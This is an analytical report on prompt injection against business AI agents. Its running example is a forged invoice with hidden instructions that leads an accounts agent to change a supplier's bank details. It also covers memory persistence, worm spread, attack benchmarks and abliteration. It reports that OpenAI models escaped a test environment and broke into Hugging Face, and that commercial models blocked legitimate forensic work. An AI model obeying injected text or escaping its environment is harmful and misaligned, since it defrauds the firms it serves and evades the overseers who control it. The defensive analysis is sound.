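All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or as no longer refusing requests. A company looking for an invoice reader has little reason to want such a model. The distributor is more likely to be harmed by a convincing copy of a model made for business use, like the fake Privacy Filter. Downloading from the original developer's account would avoid most such copies, but many developers leave it to volunteers to make compressed versions.

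As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a breach at a business to a backdoor in a model's chat template or weights. Researchers have found only a small number of files with malicious templates, which is consistent with the lack of reported template breaches. The lack of reports is much less reassuring for weights, because no hub scan can rule out a backdoor in them and a victim might never connect a stolen key with the model. In Haryati and Zychlinski's tests, the theft appeared in the agent's log as a single shell command at the start of a conversation.

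## How prompt injection takes control of a workflow agent

An attacker can reach the plumbing parts distributor's agent just by sending an invoice to the accounts address. Prompt injection doesn't require a missing login, a stolen key or a tampered file.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The model receives the system prompt, the request to process an invoice, and the text of the email and PDF as one sequence of tokens. The chat template's markers between these parts are also tokens. Training makes a model more likely to follow a system prompt than a sentence in a document, but this is only a learned tendency, and no part of the model checks who wrote an instruction before the model acts on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that does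 not create a hard security boundary.

Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the program first send the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the invoice numbered …", and then supply the value separately. The database has already parsed the command when the value arrives, so it treats whatever fills the gap as data. If a supplier put a deletion command in the invoice number field, the database would search for an invoice with that text as its number and find none.

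SQL has a strict grammar that separates commands from values. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a model only ever predicts the "next token".

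Parameterised queries in the supplier database would not protect the distributor from prompt injection, because a hijacked agent submits a valid request with a valid account number, and the database carries it out correctly.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In the first attacks, users typed text that overrode a developer's instructions. The indirect form followed in February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues planted instructions on web pages that Microsoft's Bing Chat read (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, 2026). David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use the term for jailbreaks. Developers who make that mistake tend to ignore prompt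 injection, because they don't mind if a chatbot embarrasses the company that trained it.

### One forged invoice, step by step

The attacker copies a real supplier's invoice, adds a passage addressed to the agent, and emails it to the business. In the passage, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks and tells the agent to update the record before doing anything else. The attacker can hide the passage from an employee who opens the PDF by using white text on a white page, or characters that a model reads but most programs don't display. Accepting invoices only from verified supplier addresses would stop a stranger, but not someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Filtering for suspicious phrases is less effective because, as David C warns, an attacker can reword the passage in endless ways.

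**The text enters the model's context.** The builder extracts the PDF's text, including the hidden passage, and places it in the prompt. The attacker's words can then influence anything the model writes. To prevent this, the distributor could have a separate model with no tools read the PDF, and have ordinary software pass the agent only an invoice number, an amount and an account number in fixed formats. The attacker's account number would still get through, but the agent would see it only as a value that doesn't match the supplier's record. Putting labels around the email's text is easier and lowers the chance of a hijacking, but the model may still follow the hidden passage.

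**The model proposes a tool call** to change the supplier's payment details to the attacker's account. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, because this agent updates payment details as part of its job. Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone can be enough when the attacker wants something the model would do anyway. A well-trained model might ignore the injected passage, but a fixed plan would be more dependable. Before opening the email, the software would set the steps for this job, which are to extract the data, look up the supplier, compare the two and reply. Injected text could still distort the reply, but it could not add a payment update to the plan.

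**The program executes the call.** The connector sends the change to the database using the company's own login, so the database accepts it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat injection in agents as a failure of authorisation. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the agent could not edit supplier records while reading a stranger's email, because a stranger cannot edit them. Alternatively, the software could hold the change until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

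The changed account details stay in the accounting system, so every Friday it pays the supplier's approved invoices into the attacker's account until the real supplier complains. An attacker who wanted information could instead have had the agent send it in a reply. A waiting period for newly changed accounts, with a notice to the supplier's old address, could catch the fraud before any money moves. Failed tool calls in the logs may reveal the attack even earlier, since attackers often need several tries to get their wording right.

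Ordinary invoice fraud can have the same result without any injection. If the distributor uses the system prompt to instruct the agent to update an account whenever a supplier announces a change, a forged announcement is enough. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would make the change, because it would be following the company's own instruction based on false information. The phone call and the waiting period work against both kinds of attack.

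### The lethal trifecta, and harm without it

Willison's "lethal trifecta" test classes a combination of tools as dangerous if it gives an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can get text to such an agent can make it fetch private data and send it out.

The distributor's agent has all three capabilities: it can look up bank details, it reads email from anyone, and it sends replies. One message could therefore make it send one supplier's bank details to another. Removing its email tool might not prevent leaks, because any tool that opens a web address or loads an image can send stolen data in the address. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed reported cases quickly by blocking such channels. A company that assembles its own tools has to find and block them itself.

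Willison designed the test for data theft, so passing it does not make an agent safe. Suppose the distributor limited its agent to reading incoming invoices and overwriting payment details. The agent could not look up private data or send it anywhere, yet the forged invoice would work just as well. The accounting system, which the agent doesn't control, would send the money. This kind of harm requires only untrusted text and the ability to change something valuable. Brodt and colleagues list a 2024 demonstration in which a prompt made an AI application alter database tables.

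### What repeated attempts add up to

Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate and 200 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The same formula supports Willison's view that a filter catching 95% of attacks is not good enough. If every attack that got past the filter worked, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

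Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once will probably fail again. Someone who sends the same PDF 200 times to the same model is largely repeating one trial. In the extreme case, 1% of texts always work and the rest never do, so 200 copies of one randomly chosen text have a 1% chance of success, not the 87% the formula gives. Smaller differences between texts, or between well and poorly protected agents, also make the formula overstate the attacker's chances.

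An attacker who can see the agent's replies can learn from failed attempts, keeping the wording that nearly worked and changing the rest. This makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A defender who notices the failures and blocks the sender lowers those odds.

Results published by Anthropic show how these effects combined in one test. An attack tool that adapted to earlier failures tried to inject instructions into Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, while the model worked as a coding agent. The table compares the measured success rates, as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

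| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rates fell below the prediction even though the tool could learn, probably because some test situations withstood almost every attempt while others failed early. Narisetty and colleagues describe the probability of failure as climbing toward certainty, but it reached only 63% after 100 attempts. Repetition still made the attacker about 13 times as likely to succeed, so the success rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker.

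Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker with many targets. If someone sends one email to each of 200 similar companies and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of hijacked agents is two, whether or not the outcomes are linked. If all 200 companies use the same model, however, the attacker is likely to hijack either no agents or a great many, rather than a few.

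### How an injection survives and spreads

The forged invoice caused its damage in one session. Brodt and colleagues argue that many newer injections behave more like malware, and call these "promptware". They divide such attacks into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe a break-in. The examples below apply the stages to the distributor.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
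|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | The agent reads the forged PDF |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak overcomes the model's training or a ban in its system prompt | The text claims to come from an administrator |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt makes the model find out which tools and data it can reach | The agent looks for a tool that edits records |
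| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | The agent saves them in a note about the supplier |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | The note tells it to check a web page every morning |
| Lateral movement | The instructions reach other agents, users or programs | A reply carries them to a supplier's email agent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The agent changes a bank account |

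Attackers can skip or combine stages, although command and control depends on persistence. The distributor's loss required only initial access and the final action, so the number of stages is a poor measure of harm.

Instructions can persist in two ways. Some stay in an old email or document and take effect when a search brings that text back into the model's context. Others enter the agent's long-term memory, which the software adds to every later conversation, so they reach the model without a search. Chu warns that a poisoned memory can influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect either when the text was stored or when it took effect. Chu also cites an experiment in which attackers who could only send the agent ordinary queries planted malicious memories with a 98.2% success rate. That figure measures only how often the memories were stored, and an agent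 may not act on all of them.

An injection can spread wherever one model's output becomes another's input. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants copy its malicious instructions into outgoing messages. Other people's assistants would then read those messages, so one successful injection could compromise many systems. Injections can spread more easily inside a company because agents often trust messages from one another. If the distributor had a second agent that summarised supplier notes for managers, a poisoned note could hijack that agent too, even though it never read outside email.

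An administrator could block these routes by requiring approval before an agent writes to its memory, or by checking outgoing messages for instructions copied from incoming ones. The message check works only after the first agent has been infected.

Brodt and colleagues applied their stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 covered four or more stages, and none covered more than five. The attack spread to other agents or systems in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 onward. Attackers achieved command and control through prompts alone in only two cases. The researchers chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by other researchers, so the trend shows what has become possible but is weak evidence of what criminals usually do.

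### Whether the flaw is structural

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because training and labelling are attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, took a similar position in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* traces the problem to the single stream of tokens and connects it to six of OWASP's ten main risks for agents.

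Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) state the structural argument mathematically in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A standard model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "update" gets the same numbers whether it appears in the company's system prompt or the attacker's PDF. The model then mixes information from both sources into the internal values that determine its tool calls.

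Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and a detector has to tell them apart using only those values. Its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the values differ between the two kinds of text. TV is 0 when the values follow the same pattern for both kinds and 1 when they never overlap, so the detector can be perfect only if TV is 1. TV is below 1 for the initial numbers because instructions and invoices share many words. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the values deeper in the model also overlap somewhat.

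The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect protection inside such a model, but the model could still protect very well. With a total variation distance of 0.998, the ideal detector would be wrong once in a thousand cases. The theorem also concerns a narrower property than resistance to injection. This property requires only that a model make the same control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, however someone encodes a message. A model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would meet that requirement without having any protection against injection.

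People who consider the problem manageable can accept all of this, because a workflow does not have to rely on the model alone. Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which a separate program decides which tool calls to allow. They also compare injection with buffer overflows, in which a program mistakes an attacker's data for code. Engineers contained buffer overflows over roughly three decades by combining several layers of protection, none of which was sufficient alone.

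Narisetty and colleagues tested one such outside program, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On the AgentDojo tasks, it cut the average attack success rate against a small open-weight model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one weak model and one handwritten attack, so a stronger attacker might do better. A study they cite of twelve defences that work on the model or its input also gives reason for caution. Almost no attacks had succeeded in earlier tests of most of these defences, but most failed over 90% of the time against attacks designed specifically for them.

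AI companies hold elements of both positions. OpenAI has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it and its competitors still sell agents. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic was confident enough in Claude Code's auto mode, which asks for approval less often, to make it the default on several paid plans. That decision does not show how often injections succeed. A permanent flaw can also cause little recorded harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again put prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 ranking, although the number of recorded incidents was relatively low.

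The evidence suggests that the weakness is built into the model, but that the workflow around it can be made safer. No known training method guarantees that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, but a program outside the model can guarantee that the model never changes a bank account. How much protection a company needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It may be acceptable for injections to make an agent misfile one support ticket in a thousand, but probably not to make it redirect one supplier payment in a thousand.

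Outside rules can also fail, because many of them depend on knowing where text came from. Most designs treat whatever the user enters as trusted. If an accounts clerk pastes a suspicious invoice into the agent's chat window and asks whether it looks genuine, the software may label the attacker's hidden passage as the clerk's own request.

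## Whether self-hosted open models are less secure than hosted ones

In the main hijacking tests of 2025 and 2026, the most resistant models were closed, but many other closed models did no better than open-weight ones. Even if a model resists hijacking, a company's data can still be stolen from the server that processes it. In autumn 2026, intruders stole customer data from several companies that host models for others.

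If the plumbing parts distributor rented its open-weight model from a hosting provider instead of running it in-house, the provider would secure the server. But the model would be just as likely to follow a hidden instruction in a forged invoice, unless the provider added a filter.

### Why jailbreak tests do not settle the question

Much of the criticism of open models concerns jailbreaks, in which the user is the adversary, rather than hijackings, in which the user is the victim. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) treats these as fundamentally different problems, although some techniques work for both.

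Developers of open models cannot prevent misuse after release. Anyone with the weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing requests, a process called abliteration. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Changing the weights may not be necessary. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short text each time.

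These results are of little use for judging the distributor's risk, because changing a supplier's bank details is part of its agent's job and may not require a jailbreak. Models seldom explicitly refuse even when an injection has a plainly harmful goal, such as stealing login keys. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models and found explicit refusals in at most 1% of attacked runs for any model. Most of the failed attacks must have failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the planted text or being unable to carry out its instructions.

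Safety training can still help indirectly. If a hijacker directs an agent to do something recognisably harmful, such as sending phishing emails or installing malware, a safety-trained model may refuse. An abliterated model is less likely to do so.

### What CAISI found about Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In a separate jailbreak test, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

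One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is itself open-weight, so the evaluation was more a comparison of countries than of open and closed models. CAISI also had a political stake in the result. Its announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary, who calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the twelvefold gap applies to models that a company would have little reason to install today.

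CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a milder verdict on a later Chinese model. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI ran it as an agent in a simulated office and planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, then tested that attack on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

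CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place, with five runs per model.

CAISI tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 with their developers' protective filters switched on, as customers receive them. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 without extra filters, because a company that downloads a model gets none by default. This is a fair comparison for a buyer, but it can't show how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the filters. Z.ai has since replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

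### A competition with the filters switched off

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan came closer to testing the models alone, because the organisers asked developers to turn off such filters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts.

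Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The rate against the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Anthropic, whose model had the lowest rate, proposed the competition and advised on its design. However, participants saw the models under random names, so they could not deliberately go easy on one.

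The researchers then took 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model and tried them on all of the original models and two new ones. The table shows the published rates for some of these models.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | Open | 35% |
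| Kimi K2, reasoning on | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the researchers had already discarded most of the failed attacks. The rates also exaggerate the differences between models, because the collection included attacks that had worked on the model under test, and it held more of these for models that participants had broken often. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the table.

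Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 worked on Opus. An attack that hijacks a very resistant closed model will therefore probably also work against companies running weaker open models, but an attack developed on an open model is less likely to work on the best closed ones. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that work on Qwen3 and failed on every closed model they tried. Publishing them helps researchers, but it also gives attackers ready-made texts to try on any company that still runs Qwen3.

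### What the newest benchmarks add

Nguyen and colleagues tested smaller models like those a distributor might run on a single machine. They gave agents 40 computing tasks, such as fixing software, and hid 56 kinds of attack in files, settings and program output. On average, the seven open-weight models followed the injected instructions in 20.2% of runs, and the 12 closed models in 19.2%. A closed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, had the highest rate, at 41.9%.

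The near-tie between open and closed models is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the open models were old, and some were too weak to complete many attacks even if they had tried. Llama 3.2 3B finished only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks. Among the closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 3.2% only because a spending limit cut its runs short. The software around the model also mattered. When the researchers repeated successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, only 22% worked again. A company therefore can't judge its own risk from a model's published score.

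Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a better-matched comparison. They gave each model 100 tasks and tried to make it call a tool unrelated to the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the injection makes it record somebody's blood pressure and pulse. The unwanted action is deliberately harmless, because a model that refuses to steal a password may be reacting to the crime without detecting that the instruction came from someone other than the user.

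The attacker was a group of AI agents that wrote injections, saw how the target model responded and shared notes on what had worked. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, all recent open-weight models, had "remarkably low resistance". The strongest attackers also hijacked the most robust models in the study, and every model did worse as the attackers became more capable. Google DeepMind tested four versions of its own closed model, Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in how Gemini compares with the open models. But it switched off Gemini's external filters, which makes the test fairer to the open models than CAISI's was.

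GLM-5.3's poor result seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference, since CAISI's own tailored attacks succeeded. The harmless goals in the Google test may explain some of the rest. If the GLM models resist mainly by recognising malicious requests, they would tend to refuse an email that asks them to steal data but follow one that asks for something routine. A change to a supplier's payment details looks routine, so the Google test may be the better guide for the distributor.

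Closed models also differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July 2026 in which attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures appear to come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5. A company that switched from an open model to a closed one for security could therefore gain a great deal or very little, depending on which closed model it chose.

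A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable to a particular technique. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which the closed Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an attacker allowed 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios. That fell to 36% when the attacker used only one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. In their own experiments, Damianakis and Psounis broke the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B with more than 90% of the 34 techniques they tried. They found Claude Haiku 5.5 more robust, but some attacks still succeeded.

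F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, scores models on general security, with higher scores being better. In July 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, while the closed models Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 scored 93.08 and 16.25. Across all these tests, the developer's training predicts a model's resistance better than whether its weights are public. The main advantage of closed models is that a few developers, Anthropic above all, have made resistance to injection a priority.

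### How customisation changes resistance

A published hijacking rate applies to the model as its developer released it. Companies that self-host often change the model, and each change may make it easier or harder to hijack.

The effects of fine-tuning are the hardest to predict. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour because the new examples train the model only for the new task. If the distributor trained its model on several thousand honest invoices, none of them would train it to ignore a planted instruction. The company would have to test its own copy to find out whether this training made the agent easier to hijack.

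Training a model to resist some attacks can also make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on attacks that were mostly variations of two templates. A different family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. Similarly, after Anthropic trained early versions of one of its models to spot injections in tool results, they became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in.

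Abliteration deliberately removes a model's refusals. CAISI tested no abliterated models, so its hijacking results do not cover them. Abliteration would probably make little difference to an attack that uses a forged invoice, but it could matter a lot for an agent that can run commands, because the model's refusal to install malware is a useful last defense.

Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely. CAISI tested a mildly compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai serves to its customers, and checked that it still did as well on science and mathematics questions. That check does not show whether compression affected the model's resistance to hijacking. The distributor might compress the model much further to fit it on an ordinary office machine, which would make CAISI's results an even less reliable guide to that resistance.

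A model's settings can also affect its security. Kimi K2 was vulnerable to 35% of the collected attacks with reasoning switched off and 30% with it on. A company may well switch reasoning off to save time and money.

Leaving a model unchanged is also risky. The distributor might keep one version for years because it works reliably, while attackers' AI tools improve. Evidence from Kurakin and colleagues suggests that the same model would then become easier to hijack. The developer of a hosted model can train a more resistant version and move its customers to it, though customers then have less control over when their agent's behaviour changes.

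### Attacks prepared on downloaded weights

If a model's weights are public, an attacker can test injected text on their own copy as many times as their hardware allows, and no provider can notice the attempts or ban the attacker. With the weights, a program can also calculate how each small change to the text affects the model's output, and use this to find wording that works.

This advantage may be shrinking. Kurakin and colleagues cite 2026 research that found such calculations work less well on large, recent models. Other methods require only feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, so an attacker can use them on a closed model by paying for access. Closed weights still make rehearsal slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

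To rehearse an attack on the distributor, someone would also have to guess which open model reads the invoices, and even then would have only the original weights, not the fine-tuned ones. But the competition results suggest that attacks often carry over between models of similar strength, so keeping the model secret gives the distributor only limited protection.

### Open models trained to resist injection

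Open weights help defenders as well. A company that holds the weights can retrain the model to resist prompt injection or alter its internal processing, whereas a customer of a closed model has to wait for the developer to make such changes.

SecAlign is the best-known method of this kind, and Meta has released models trained with it. In training, the model is given inputs that contain an injection, each with two possible answers, and learns to prefer the answer that does what the user asked over the one that obeys the injection. The original version used only two simple types of attack in training, but its developers reported that the trained models also resisted stronger ones.

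Later tests were less encouraging. According to Damianakis and Psounis, attackers who adapted their methods broke Meta's version. A 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model also took part in the Gray Swan competition, where participants began to break it much more often between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think someone may have found a strategy at that point that others could reuse. They describe the open-weight group, which includes SecAlign, as generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

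*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tests a more radical change, in which the model tracks where each piece of text came from. This addresses the structural weakness that Pant and colleagues described. In a basic test, four open models without special training followed between 32.5% and 49.1% of injections. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to under 1%, but on an unfamiliar set of attacks, the fine-tuned Mistral model still failed 17.8% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the version that tracked origins. However, these tests used fixed collections of attacks, which have made many earlier defences look stronger than they were.

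Ordinary open models are also improving. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method, reports that Qwen3.8-27B already had low attack success rates on two standard benchmarks before the researchers added any defence. The distributor could run a model of that size itself, but it should still expect adaptive attackers to succeed more often than those benchmarks suggest.

### When the hosting provider is breached

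A hosting provider may employ a security team, but it also holds many customers' data in one place. Fireworks, a hosting company with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company discovered the first on 6 October. A known criminal group had stolen account and billing information, along with secrets that give access to other systems.

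The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later, the intruders reached those machines through the provider and ran their own program on them. They gained access to internal data, invoices, payment histories and customers' datasets. Fireworks says that the first breach affected a limited number of accounts and that it has notified affected customers in both cases.

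One of these customers was Notion, a maker of note and document software. It had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort data about how its customers used AI. Notion learned of the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems and deleted its data at Fireworks. Four days later, Fireworks warned Notion that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. Some people who had signed up only for Notion may therefore have had their data exposed by a breach that started at a company two steps removed from Notion.

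The distributor would face a similar chain if it sent invoices through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to a pool of hosting providers. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million test prompts through AI services and hid a unique link or password in each. If anyone used one, Dragos knew which prompt they had read and where it had gone.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been stealing data inside three providers, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. At one provider, the thief copied every test request Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, including those the provider rejected before they reached a model. The thief tried some of the stolen cloud keys within hours. Dragos believes the thieves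 almost certainly copied real customers' prompts as well.

Some of the stolen requests used Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to store the prompt. An intruder can still copy the prompt as it arrives. OpenRouter removed the three providers, withdrew the setting from 125 of the services it lists and notified customers who might be affected. It said nobody had broken into OpenRouter itself.

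Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, individuals offered models at very low prices and recorded buyers' prompts. One seller, on a home connection in France, tried to log in to servers with passwords found in two of those prompts. Another routing service had been passing some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. The same thing happened with prompts sent to American companies that resell those models, so choosing an American host did not keep the prompts away from the laboratory.

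Dragos could detect a theft only if the thief used what they stole, so it may have missed others. But three breached providers are weak evidence about the average provider when the number Dragos tested is unknown. The cases also concern hosting and resale, and do not show how well Anthropic or OpenAI protect prompts sent directly to them.

Self-hosting would keep the distributor's invoices away from all of these companies, but the distributor would then have to secure the server itself. The thousands of open Ollama servers suggest that many operators do this badly, and the NEAR AI breach showed that a specialist can fail too. Comparing known breaches cannot show which option is safer, because nobody plants test passwords in a small company's private server, and a theft of data from it might never become public.

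Self-hosting on a private network probably reduces the risk for a company with capable administrators and sensitive data. A company that would leave the server exposed and unpatched is better off with an established provider, as long as it knows which companies will handle its prompts.

### Why Hugging Face investigated with a self-hosted model

Hugging Face's need for a self-hosted model had little to do with cost. On 16 July 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when they escaped the isolated test environment.

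Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial models, but these blocked the work. The investigation required showing the models the attacker's commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that blocked the investigators. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through a record of more than 17,000 events. The record contained login details, which never left the company's systems.

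Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. The company earns its money from open models, so the advice suits its business, but the problem was real and the solution worked. It did not argue that the hosted models' safeguards were wrong, and it has shared its experience with their providers.

The case supports keeping a self-hosted model available for investigations, where it helped that the model refused fewer requests. Reading strangers' email is a different job, for which the distributor needs a model that ignores instructions from outsiders. The attacker's records could also contain injected instructions, so an investigator's model should not have access to anything it could damage.

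### The open-weights letter and its critics

In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation illustrates that last point. Many of the signatories profit when open models spread, for instance by selling the chips and cloud services that run them.

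Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Anthropic sells closed models, so it also has a commercial interest. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later told a summit in Dublin that companies using Chinese models were risking their security.

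The critics' strongest argument is about misuse. A developer can block an abusive customer of a closed model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute therefore warns that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The letter's supporters can reply that attackers have already downloaded capable models, so a ban on new releases would mainly deprive defenders of better ones. The strength of that reply depends on how much more dangerous the next models will be, which neither side can know yet.

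Both sides have weaker arguments about security in business. A commentary by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites five CAISI reports as evidence of serious vulnerabilities in Chinese models, but CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 were mixed. The letter's supporters can point to openly published defences such as SecAlign, but attackers have broken Meta's version of it. A ban would also not protect the distributor's existing agent, which would keep reading invoices with the same weights and permission to change bank accounts.

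## Prompt injection incidents in deployed agents

Most published prompt injection cases are demonstrations by researchers attacking their own accounts or test systems. The table sorts the main cases into three classes. In a demonstration, a researcher made the attack work on a live product or released software. In a malicious attempt, somebody tried it on real users, but no victim is known. In a case with a confirmed victim, an outsider used or changed a company's or user's systems without permission.

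| Date | Product | Model | Entry point | Access abused | Outcome | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Closed | Email | The user's mail and files | Private data left through an image address | Demonstration |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q coding extension | Closed | The extension's official release | Local files and cloud resources | An instruction to delete data reached users but failed to run | Malicious attempt |
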